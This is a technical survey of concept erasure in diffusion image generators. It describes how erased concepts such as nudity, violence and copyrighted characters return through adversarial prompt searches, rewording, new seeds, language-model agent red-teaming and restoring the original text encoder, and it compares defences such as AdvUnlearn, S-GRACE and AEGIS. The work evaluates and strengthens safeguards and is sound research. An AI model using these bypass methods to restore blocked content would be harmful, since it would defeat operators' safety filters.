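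White-box testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case, though it is usually defended as measuring it. A successful search proves that a bad input exists, but a poor search can miss one. When Chin and colleagues switched SLD's safeguard off during the search and back on for the test, P4D's success rate against SLD's strongest setting rose from 26% to 41%. The safeguard had kept the search from finding prompts that worked despite it. The choice of search space has a similar effect. When Lu and colleagues attacked UCE, UnlearnDiffAtk's tokens restored the erased concept in 26.8% of images, while a learned embedding restored it in 71.2%.

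## Rewording the request or changing the random seed

An erased concept can also return without any optimisation when someone describes it in other words or runs the same prompt with a new seed. Ordinary users do both all the time, but many tests cover only one of them well. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) checks for an erased object using 200 images from a single template, "a photo of the" followed by the object's name, so it covers many seeds but only one wording. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses 5,056 prompts, with only four images for each.

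### Language-model agents as testers

In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a group of language model agents to devise tests. The agents receive an erased model and a task, such as finding out whether the model can still generate Mickey Mouse. They start from one idea taken from a research paper and can search a library of summaries of such papers. One agent proposes a way to bring the concept back and another criticises the proposal. After two rounds of debate, a third agent writes and runs the code, and a summary of the result goes into the next attempt. The agents make ten attempts per concept, generating ten images in each.

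The agents have the model's weights and write their own code, so this is a white-box test, and they can do more than reword prompts.

The ten concepts were three objects, three artists' styles, two characters, nudity and violence. A vision-language model judged the images, and a detection counted only if the model's stated confidence was at least 80%. NudeNet also checked for nudity. The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4 after concept erasure with ESD, with 100 images per concept and testing method. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the erased concept. Lu and colleagues designed the fixed probes by hand, and the last column gives the results for GPT-5 when it was simply asked for adversarial prompts.

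| Concept | Agents | Fixed probes | Ring-A-Bell | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80 | 91 | 76 | 56 |
| Bird | 92 | 74 | 92 | 8 |
| Dog | 60 | 87 | 90 | 52 |
| Andy Warhol | 40 | 25 | 30 | 1 |
| Pablo Picasso | 25 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | 90 | 57 | 56 | 0 |
| Mickey Mouse | 20 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Superman | 17 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Nudity | 67 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Violence | 20 | 27 | 54 | 2 |
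| Average | 51.1 | 40.8 | 48.9 | 12.6 |

The agents beat the fixed probes by about ten points. Ring-A-Bell's ten scores average 48.9%, not the 45.9% printed in the paper, so the agents' lead over it is only 2.2 points. With 1,000 images per method, that gap could easily be chance. The agents did best on styles and characters, where they outscored all five alternatives on every concept. For airplanes, dogs, nudity and violence, at least one simpler method found more failures.

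GPT-5's poor score shows that asking a strong language model is not enough to find these weaknesses. In another comparison, a language model wrote phrases that refer to the concept indirectly, and the average rose to 37.5%. Knowing what kind of request to try seems to matter a good deal.

Xue and colleagues also ran the agents on five other erasure methods, counting an attempt as successful if any of its ten images showed the concept. By this generous measure, 68% of attempts succeeded against ESD and against SPM, which adds small removable modules to the model. The rate was 59% for EAP, which finds and protects the concepts that erasure would damage most, and 57% for UCE. It was 50% for SalUn, which changes only the weights most involved in the concept, and 34% for MACE, which edits cross-attention through low-rank adapters. Training ESD for longer lowered its rate to 39%. Some of the apparent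 resistance of MACE and the longer-trained ESD came from the agents' code failing to run. It ran in only 73% of attempts on MACE and 71% on the longer-trained ESD, compared with 92% on the standard ESD.

All ten attempts failed for three of the sixty combinations of erasure method and concept: Superman after MACE, and both Superman and Mickey Mouse after UCE. But ten attempts is a small sample. Against the model with Picasso's style erased, four of ten attempts succeeded in the main experiment and one of ten in a separate run from the same starting idea. Differences of a few points between erasure methods therefore mean little.

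The tests cost an estimated $0.19 in language-model fees per successful attempt. Rewording alone can also be enough to restore erased content. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with only query access restored nudity in 97.8% of cases on average across five erasure methods, compared with 56.2% for the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk.

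### Erasing a name and leaving the description

Indirect requests work because an image generator links a concept to many different words. It learned Mario from captions that mention his clothes, his job, the games and the other characters, as well as his name. Many erasure methods train only on the name, alone or in a stock phrase.

In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a prompt's embedding can change before the model stops generating the concept. They mixed random noise into the embedding of a prompt for a photo of a church and used the result to generate images with the unedited Stable Diffusion. A classifier's top prediction was "church" for 86% of the images without noise, 75% at a noise ratio of 0.3 and 38% at 0.5. The concept had almost disappeared at 0.8. Many embeddings near the original therefore produce churches, and erasure aimed at a single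 embedding may leave many of the others still able to do so. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* similarly found, in tests of six erasure methods, that erasure affects close neighbours of the target but weakens further away.

In its scoring, the *EMMA* benchmark (2025) separates prompts that name the concept from short and long descriptions that avoid the name, to check whether a method has removed the concept or only its link to a word.

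Pham, Truong and colleagues ran such a test on Mario. A vision-language model compared each generated image with a reference picture and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4, which they rescaled to 0–100. When the prompt named Mario and little else, the UCE model scored 9.6 and the ESD model 9.8. When the prompt described his appearance and setting without naming him, the scores were 77.3 and 48.5. The test without his name used one description and 200 seeds, so another description could give quite different scores.

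### Training on varied contexts

The remedy in *Unlearn in Context* is to erase the concept in many settings at once. A language model writes a set of everyday contexts $c$, such as "waving". Training then pairs the target $c_e$ with a neutral stand-in $c_a$ in the same context:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\,c+c_e,\,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,\,c+c_a,\,t)\big\|_2^2$$

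If the target is the actor Henry Cavill and the stand-in is "a man", the edited model learns to treat "Henry Cavill waving" as the original model treats "a man waving". Both prompts include waving, so the loss does not penalize the model for keeping it. UCE has no such training loop, so its version blends a small amount of related words into the name's embedding and adds those words to the preserve list.

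Pairing varied prompts with matching stand-ins helps the model keep its ability to generate other objects. When Pham, Truong and colleagues erased five objects from an ESD model, a classifier still recognised other objects in 47% of images. Adding varied prompts without matching stand-ins lowered this to 35%, while adding both raised it to 73%, compared with 82% for the unedited model.

For Mario, varied contexts helped when the prompt contained his name, but results without the name were mixed. The table gives resemblance scores, so lower is better. AGE is the method of Bui and colleagues, and ACE trains the model's unconditional prediction as well as the prompted one.

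| Method | Named: standard | Named: varied | Described: standard | Described: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 8.4 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 0.5 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| EAP | 6.1 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

When prompts described Mario without naming him, recovery fell for EAP and AGE and rose for the other three methods. The paper's main text reports this test only for EAP, one of the two that improved. The gain may be uneven because every training prompt still contains the name, so training covers Mario fighting or jumping but never an unnamed figure who looks like him. UCE's preserve list included "plumber" and "character", so the edit protects those words. ACE resists the description with or without varied contexts, perhaps because it changes the model's output even when the prompt gives no hint of the target.

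Training on varied prompts can also make erasure less effective when a prompt gives only the object's name, even as it improves erasure on prompts like those used in training. With the standard ESD model for five objects, the erased object was among a classifier's top five predictions in 7% of images from bare prompts and 36% of images from prompts that set the object in a scene. After training on varied contexts, the rate rose to 31% for bare prompts and fell to 14% for scene prompts.

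For the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, the effect again depended on the unlearning method. On one of the three prompt sets, with NudeNet's threshold at 0.5, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 29% against ESD but rose from 33% to 40% against AGE.

### Same prompt, different seed

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, from September 2026, also measures how often a new seed alone brings a concept back. The researchers ran 200 nudity prompts with the benchmark's own seed, set aside those that produced nudity, and reran the remaining, apparently safe prompts with twenty other seeds. They did not optimise the noise or the wording. To detect nudity, they used OpenNSFW2, which gives a whole image a nudity score, and counted any score above 0.5 as a failure.

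| Erasure method | Prompts that failed on the first seed (of 200) | Nudity in new images from prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 169 | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 152 | 55% |
| UCE | 71 | 25% |
| EAP | 65 | 25% |
| MACE | 61 | 22% |
| Receler | 39 | 12% |
| ESD | 28 | 7% |
| ACE | 28 | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 | 1% |

For the methods that worked reasonably well, the concept returned in roughly 4% to 25% of images. The figure of up to 55% highlighted in the paper comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly erased nudity in the first place. SalUn's rate was 1%, but with a marked loss of quality, as its CLIP score fell from 0.247 to 0.200, the lowest of any method in the comparison.

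A single seed does not distort the overall failure rate. ESD failed on 28 of 200 images with one seed (14.0%) and on 510 of 4,000 with twenty (12.75%). But passing once does not show that a particular prompt is safe. The ESD figures imply that prompts that failed on the first seed also failed on about half of the other seeds, while those that passed still failed on 7% of them.

The researchers trace the problem to the way erasure methods train. At each step, the program picks starting noise at random, and most of it leads to images without the concept, from which the model learns little. Their fix, Adaptive Noise Sampling, weights the erasure loss $\mathcal{L}$ by how strongly each starting noise $x_T$ brings out the concept:

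$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(x_T,c)}{Z(c)}\,\mathcal{L}\right]$$

$A$ is a detector's confidence that the image shows the concept, and $Z$ is the average confidence over all starting noise, which the program estimates from a batch. If four samples score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so nearly all the training goes to the one sample that still shows the concept. In practice, the program tests twenty samples of starting noise per step and trains on the four with the highest scores.

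With this change, failures in 4,000 images fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 491 to 60 for ACE, from 693 to 326 for Receler and from 1,142 to 638 for EAP. Training ESD took seven and a half hours instead of four and a half. NudeNet guided the training and OpenNSFW2 scored the images, so the model could not score well merely by learning to evade the classifier that scored it.

Five people also labelled 2,000 images per method. Their labels confirmed the improvement, but they found nudity in more images than the software flagged. For the standard ESD model, the raters found nudity in 24% of images, compared with 5.3% for NudeNet and 12.75% for OpenNSFW2, though the raters saw images from only half of the prompts. By their count, the new training reduced ESD's rate to 2.75% but Receler's only from 33% to 22%.

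### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose a prompt produces the erased concept on a fraction $p$ of seeds. Each new seed is an independent draw, so the chance that none of $n$ images shows the concept is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.02$, a tester who tries ten seeds will miss the concept about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$).

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs $0.98^n\le 0.05$, which gives

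$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3$$

or 149 images. For small failure rates, $3/p$ is a good approximation, and here it gives 150. A prompt that fails on one seed in a thousand would need about 3,000.

A clean result can rule out little. The last column below, calculated with the same formula, gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time.

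| Images from one prompt | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate | Failure rate a clean result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 4 | 92% | 53% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 20 | 67% | 14% |
| 30 | 55% | 10% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* uses four images per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average over thousands of prompts but gives almost no information about any single prompt. Even twenty images without the erased concept are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. If a thousand people on a public service each submit a prompt with a 2% failure rate once, about twenty of them will get the concept.

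The calculation covers only the wording tested. Weng and colleagues' plain-prompt test used five templates with thirty seeds each, or 150 images per object. If every template failed on 2% of seeds, the test would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. But all five templates name the object, so adding seeds would not show what happens when someone describes it instead.

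## Adversarial training: AdvUnlearn and its successors

The attacks described so far begin after the developer has finished erasing a concept, whereas adversarial training searches for adversarial inputs during the erasure. The method comes from image classification, where developers make a classifier harder to fool by generating misleading images during training and teaching it the right answer for each. For an image generator, the training program repeatedly searches for a prompt that still restores the concept, then erases the concept under that prompt.

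*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied adversarial training to ESD and called the result AdvUnlearn. Zhang had also led the work on UnlearnDiffAtk, which became the main test of AdvUnlearn.

### Two nested problems

Write $\theta$ for the weights under training and $\theta_0$ for the frozen original. The inner problem keeps $\theta$ fixed and searches for a prompt $c'$ that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model does for the concept $c$:

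$$c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2$$

This is P4D's objective, used here by the developer. The search does not have to produce real words, so the program puts a free vector in front of the concept's name and adjusts it over 30 steps.

The outer problem keeps that prompt fixed and changes the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in R}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,r,t)\big\|_2^2$$

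The first term is the ESD loss with the adversarial prompt in place of the plain name. The second, the retention term, has weight $\gamma$ and penalises the edited model for departing from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts $r$ from a list $R$. The program alternates between the two problems a thousand times and starts each search from a new random vector.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method without the retention term, training the denoiser to erase nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 73.2% for plain ESD to 43.5%, but FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5 and ordinary prompts produced visibly worse images. Adding the retention term lowered FID to 19.9 but raised the attack's success rate to 64.8%, only about eight points below the rate for ESD.

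The contents of the list also affect robustness. It holds 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" plus an object from COCO, and a language model first removes any that might lead to the erased concept. In the final version of AdvUnlearn, skipping this filter raised the attack success rate from 21.1% to 38.0%, probably because keeping a prompt that sometimes produces bare skin on the list trains the model to keep producing it.

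### Why AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder

The final version leaves the denoiser alone and trains the text encoder. For nudity, the choice made more difference than the adversarial search had:

| Method | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8 | 19.9 |
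| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Zhang and colleagues chose to train the text encoder instead of the denoiser partly because it is smaller and so trains faster. Earlier research had also found that it controls much of a picture's content, and one encoder can serve several generators. Their encoder cut the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It helped less in two customised models, DreamShaper (90.1% to 61.3%) and Protogen (83.1% to 43.0%).

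That portability also makes the erasure easy to undo. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, and the original text encoder is a public CLIP model, so anyone who holds the weights can put the old encoder back without searching for an adversarial prompt. The method therefore suits a service whose operator controls which encoder runs, but it offers little protection for published weights.

The table also does not show how much of the robustness comes from the search. Plain ESD on the text encoder had an attack rate of 3.5% without any search, though it ruined the pictures. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a text encoder trained with the retention term but without the search, which would show how much the search adds. They do show that a weaker search gives a weaker defence, as the attack rate rose from 21.1% to 28.9% when the search used one step instead of 30.

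### Robustness and its price

The next table sets AdvUnlearn beside its baselines. ScissorHands, which has not come up before, scrubs the network connections most sensitive to the concept.

| Erased concept | Method | Attack success (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Nudity | UCE | 79.6 | 17.10 | 0.309 |
| | ESD | 73.2 | 18.18 | 0.302 |
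| | AdvUnlearn | 21.1 | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| | SalUn | 11.3 | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 96 | 16.31 | 0.311 |
| | Ablating Concepts | 72 | 17.50 | 0.310 |
| | ESD | 36 | 18.71 | 0.304 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 2 | 16.96 | 0.308 |
| Church | SalUn | 62 | 17.38 | 0.312 |
| | ESD | 60 | 20.95 | 0.300 |
| | ScissorHands | 6 | 68.02 | 0.277 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 6 | 18.06 | 0.305 |

For Van Gogh and churches, AdvUnlearn beats ESD on all three measures. For nudity, its robustness comes with a drop in CLIP score of 0.021 from the original model's, close to SalUn's drop of 0.024. Zhang and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score as significantly better than SalUn's, but this is true only of FID. AdvUnlearn's images look natural but follow their prompts about as loosely as SalUn's.

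The developer chooses how much quality to give up for robustness by setting the retention weight. With a weight of 0.1, the attack on the nudity model succeeded 13.2% of the time and the CLIP score was 0.282. With a weight of 0.7, the figures were 36.6% and 0.300. The published result uses a weight of 0.3. Nudity was also harder to erase in that it required training many more of the encoder's layers, while the first layer was enough for styles and objects.

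Neither average reflects odder side effects. For example, after "tench" was erased, the prompt "baby tench in a pond" produced a human baby in a pond.

The inner search makes adversarial training slow. Each round took 79 seconds on a workstation graphics card, or about 22 hours for a thousand rounds. The one-step version takes about three and a half hours.

### Receler, RACE, RECE and STEREO

Other adversarial methods also alternate between searching and erasing, but they differ in what they search for or which part of the model they edit.

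Receler freezes the generator and trains small added modules called "erasers" in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. It trains them against learned adversarial prompts and penalises changes to parts of an image that do not show the erased concept. Since the erasers are separate modules, someone with the weights can remove them.

RACE reduces the computation needed for the search. Judging a candidate prompt properly requires averaging the denoising error over many time steps and noise samples. RACE instead picks one time step and one noise sample, uses them for the entire search, and then updates the denoiser.

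RECE does without gradient descent and builds on UCE's formula. After a UCE edit, it asks which embedding $u$ would make the new cross-attention matrices give what the old ones gave for the concept:

$$\min_u\ \sum_i\big\|W_i^{\mathrm{new}}u-W_i^{\mathrm{old}}c\big\|_2^2$$

This is another least-squares problem, so it also has a closed-form solution. RECE adds $u$ to the list of things to erase, applies UCE again, and repeats. This takes about three seconds and closes some of the gaps that a single edit leaves.

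STEREO separates the search for attacks from the final erasure. In the first stage, it alternates between erasing the concept and running Concept Inversion on the result, and it collects every learned embedding that brings the concept back. It then discards the damaged model, returns to the original, and erases the concept once, using all the collected embeddings. An anchor, a broader prompt that the model should still follow, limits the harm in this second stage.

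*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on erasing nudity. Yin, Tian and colleagues ran some of the methods themselves and took other results from earlier papers. The last row is their own method, S-GRACE. They computed FID and CLIP score from 30,000 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 10,000, and they multiplied the CLIP score by 100.

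| Method | Ordinary prompts (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | FID | CLIP score | Training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 100 | 14.05 | 31.34 | – |
| ESD | 14.0 | 80.0 | 14.36 | 30.12 | 40 |
| RECE | 15.5 | 65.5 | 14.45 | 30.95 | under 1 |
| RACE | 5.0 | 47.0 | 16.05 | 29.42 | 72 |
| Receler | 26.8 | 42.3 | 14.10 | 31.02 | 90 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 31.0 | 15.70 | 30.23 | 40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.04 | 29.30 | 1,170 |
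| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 12.7 | 15.01 | 29.44 | 4 |

The two methods that resist the attack best have nearly the lowest CLIP scores, and Receler, which keeps the model closest to the original, fails to block more than a quarter of ordinary prompts. RACE is the exception to this trade-off, since it is less robust than AdvUnlearn, has a worse FID, and has a barely better CLIP score.

### S-GRACE: a better search from one sample

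Yin and colleagues attribute the long training times to a poor search for adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample of noise and time step for each step of its search, and RACE draws one for the whole search. Yin and colleagues tested both ways of sampling on half-erased ESD models and compared the resulting prompts with those from a search using a hundred samples. Images from the hundred-sample search had a CLIP score of 26.2 against a description of the concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh and churches, compared with 25.0 for AdvUnlearn's way of sampling and 23.8 for RACE's. A poor search therefore trains the model against prompts that capture the concept less fully.

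S-GRACE keeps RACE's single sample and adds a hint. If $\tau$ is the original text encoder, the search minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos\big(\tau(c),\tau(c')\big)\big]$$

The second term rewards prompts whose encoding points the same way as the concept's. With it, the score rose from 23.8 to 24.7.

The erasure step never runs the denoiser, which saves most of the time. It trains only the text encoder, $\tau_\theta$, on eight adversarial prompts $c'$ and sixteen related but harmless phrases $r$ that a language model suggests:

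$$\mathbb{E}_{c'}\Big[1+\cos\big(\tau(c),\tau_\theta(c')\big)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{c'}\Big[1-\cos\big(\tau(c'),\tau_\theta(c')\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_r\big\|\tau(r)-\tau_\theta(r)\big\|_2^2$$

The first term pushes the new encoding of an adversarial prompt away from the concept, while the second keeps it near its old position, which was close to the concept. The resulting encoding is similar to the concept but distinct from it, so the developer does not have to choose a replacement. The third term protects the harmless phrases. Four rounds take four minutes.

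An ablation removed each component in turn. Removing either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to zero, but the model could no longer generate coherent images (its FID was about 90). Without the hint in the search, the attack succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the full method. Both of these versions train the text encoder and differ only in the prompts they train against. This comparison fills part of the gap in the AdvUnlearn study by showing that editing the text encoder is not enough when the search is poor.

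S-GRACE does much worse on concepts that have no single visual form. UnlearnDiffAtk restored violence in 37.6% of cases and illegal activity in 73.5%. Yin and colleagues examined the prompts that the search had found for these two concepts and saw that the prompts missed the concept in every round.

### AEGIS and the claim to improve both

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer can achieve both robustness and retention. They start from the observation that erasing one word does not fully erase related ones. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions had shifted a lot for "nudity" and "naked", but much less for "sexual" and "erotic".

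Their remedy changes what ESD steers away from. In place of the concept's name, the target uses a learned embedding $a$, which the program finds by minimising

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,a,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2+\big\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,a,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2$$

If $a$ could produce any prediction, the best one would be halfway between the original model's prediction for the concept and the edited model's current one. Li and colleagues believe that this brings $a$ close to the centre of the family of related words, but this is a hypothesis about why the method works, since no related word appears in the formula. As in AdvUnlearn, the method also trains against an adversarial prompt. To save time, it improves $a$ and the prompt by one step per round and reuses them in the next round.

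AEGIS uses no list of harmless prompts. It measures retention by how far the weights have moved, $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, whose gradient $g_r$ is simply $\theta-\theta_0$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss. When the two conflict, meaning that the next erasing step would carry the weights further from the original, the program replaces $g_e$ with

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

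For a model with two weights, if $g_e=(-3,4)$, $g_r=(2,0)$ and $\omega=1$, the inner product is −6 and the result is $(-3,4)+1.5\times(2,0)=(0,4)$. The program drops the part of the step that leads directly away from the original model and keeps the perpendicular part. It starts with $\omega=0$ to let erasure make progress first, then raises $\omega$ during training.

For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk had a success rate of 8.5% against the full method, 52.1% without the learned target, and 26.2% without the projection. Removing the projection also raised FID from 17.4 to 19.8. On one workstation GPU, training took 2.0 hours, compared with 1.0 for ESD and 31.2 for AdvUnlearn.

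The comparison with AdvUnlearn flatters AEGIS. Li and colleagues wanted every method to edit the denoiser, so they used the weaker version of AdvUnlearn. For nudity they give that version's attack rate, 64.8%, next to the FID and CLIP score that Zhang and colleagues had reported for the text-encoder version. Set against the stronger version, AEGIS looks like this (attack success is for UnlearnDiffAtk):

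| Concept | AdvUnlearn in the AEGIS paper (%) | AdvUnlearn in its own paper (%) | AEGIS (%) | FID: AdvUnlearn, own paper | FID: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 64.8 | 21.1 | 8.5 | 19.34 | 17.43 |
| Van Gogh's style | 38 | 2 | 12 | 16.96 | 17.25 |
| Church | 58 | 6 | 6 | 18.06 | 19.06 |
| Garbage truck | 24 | 8 | 8 | 17.92 | 19.84 |
| Parachute | 52 | 14 | 16 | 17.78 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 40 | 4 | 6 | 17.26 | 17.26 |

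AEGIS is ahead on both measures only in the nudity row. In the other rows it ties or does slightly worse, and a difference of two points is a single prompt out of fifty. Some of the figures are also doubtful. The two papers report the same FIDs for parachute and tench to two decimal places. In the AEGIS results for Van Gogh, Receler has the same attack success rates as ESD under both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, and RECE has the same rates as Forget-Me-Not, which suggests that columns were copied. Yin and colleagues measured a 0% success rate against Receler for both attacks.

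AEGIS changes the denoiser, so restoring the original text encoder does not undo it, an advantage the table does not show. Its results for nudity are strong among methods that change the denoiser. They did not fully carry over to Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the attack success rate was 26.8% for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh. Li and colleagues say that the edited model remains less useful than the original.

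### Attacks the training did not prepare for

A defence trained on one attack may stop only that attack. Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an unseen attack for AdvUnlearn because its loss differs from the one used to generate attacks during training. That loss comes from P4D, which differs from UnlearnDiffAtk only in the noise it takes as its target. Both attacks also put their tokens in front of the prompt, where AdvUnlearn puts its vector during training. P4D succeeded on 19.7% of the 142 nudity prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 21.1%, a difference of two prompts.

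Concept Inversion, which uses a single reusable vector, is less closely related. Against AdvUnlearn, it restored nudity 39.4% of the time, Van Gogh's style 28% (compared with 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk), churches 36% (6%) and garbage trucks 44% (8%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that textual inversion can teach a model objects that were not in its training data. Pham and colleagues' 2023 controls, which used unfamiliar film characters and missing digits, make that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

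Yin and colleagues ran Concept Inversion against four of the defences, again for nudity:

| Defence | What it trains against | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Concept Inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Vectors from a one-sample search | 47.0 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Vectors in front of the name | 21.1 | 57.8 |
| S-GRACE | The same, with a hint from the text encoder | 12.7 | 59.9 |
| STEREO | Embeddings from Concept Inversion | 31.0 | 5.6 |

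STEREO is trained on Concept Inversion and stops it almost completely, but it does worse than AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE against UnlearnDiffAtk. S-GRACE does worse than STEREO against Concept Inversion. A low attack success rate therefore reflects how well the training matches the test as much as how much of the concept is left. This caveat applies to AEGIS as it does to AdvUnlearn. Both use P4D's loss in their inner search, and Li and colleagues measured AEGIS's robustness with P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, which all search for text.

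In these tests, the attacker at least runs a new search on each finished model, but does not design the attack around the defence. An attack designed around AdvUnlearn or S-GRACE would skip the text encoder and adjust the vectors that go into the denoiser, which both methods leave unchanged.

### Removing parts of the network

Methods based on pruning or sparse autoencoders instead try to locate where the network represents the concept and intervene there, without adversarial search.

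ConceptPrune scores neurons in the denoiser's feed-forward layers by how strongly they respond when the model draws the concept, then sets the most responsive to zero. But one neuron often contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each stands for one thing. SAEUron attaches sparse autoencoders to the running model and suppresses the features linked to the concept. This sampling-time intervention slowed generation by 73% in tests by *Concept Acupuncturist*.

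*Concept Acupuncturist* proposes ConceptACP, which uses the autoencoder only during training. It scores each feature by its share of a layer's activity on prompts with the concept, minus its share on prompts without it. It then reverses the high-scoring features, computes the layer's resulting output, and trains only that layer to produce this output directly. Suppressing a single feature was enough to remove nudity from a picture, but no single feature accounted for churches.

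*Concept Acupuncturist* tested five methods on SDXL-Turbo and found ConceptPrune the most robust. UnlearnDiffAtk prompts restored the erased concept in 8.3% of cases for ConceptPrune, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes, compared with 12.9% for ConceptACP, 17.9% for UCE, 25.0% for SAEUron and 31.3% for ESD.

These prompts came from a search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so nobody had adapted them to SDXL-Turbo, let alone to each defence. Even the unedited model produced the concept from only 31.1% of them. Plain requests worked far better, as the shares of images showing the concept make clear:

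| Method | Nudity: plain prompts (%) | Nudity: transferred attack (%) | Church: plain prompts (%) | Church: transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL-Turbo) | 88.4 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 44.3 |
| ESD | 74.9 | 30.8 | 96.4 | 45.5 |
| UCE | 69.4 | 30.4 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| SAEUron | 75.2 | 18.1 | 80.0 | 35.2 |
| ConceptACP | 2.4 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 15.9 |
| ConceptPrune | 28.8 | 1.4 | 78.4 | 15.9 |

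ConceptPrune ranks first under attack, although it still generates a church in 78% of images when a user asks for one. A user who wants a church would therefore have no reason to use the attack. The ranking shows only that ConceptPrune is good at resisting garbled prompts from another model.

How much ConceptPrune reduces image quality depends on the generator. On SDXL-Turbo, the FID between its images and the unedited model's on unrelated prompts averaged 37.4 across the four concepts, compared with 30.5 for ConceptACP. On the larger SDXL, the averages were 197.3 and 43.4. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they were similar, at 81.1 and 82.3, but ConceptPrune left churches in 72% of images and parachutes in 74%, compared with 4% and 2% for ConceptACP.

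## Testing for a concept without relying on the prompt

Adversarial training blocks more of the prompts that bring a concept back, but a diffusion model's output depends on more than the prompt. The model starts from noise, it can continue an image that another program began, and anyone with the weights can steer the generation partway through. If erasure only stops prompts from producing the concept, the concept may still return through one of these other means.

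Lu and colleagues built a set of probes to test whether a model can still generate a concept after it has been erased. A probe can test this even if a real attacker couldn't use it. They ran the probes on seven erasure methods and thirteen concepts (ten objects and three artists' styles) and generated more than 100,000 images.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways in which erasure could work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model can still draw the concept but steers away from it when a prompt asks for it. In *destruction-based removal*, images of the concept become less likely whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

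$$\log P(x\mid c)=\log P(x)+\log P(c\mid x)-\log P(c)$$

The first term on the right measures how readily the model produces the image without a prompt, and the second measures how strongly it associates the image with the prompt. The third is the same for every image. Avoidance lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged, while destruction lowers the first. Suppose one in 200 of a model's unprompted images shows a church. Pure avoidance doesn't change that share, even though the prompt "church" now produces images of empty fields. Destruction also removes the churches from the unprompted images.

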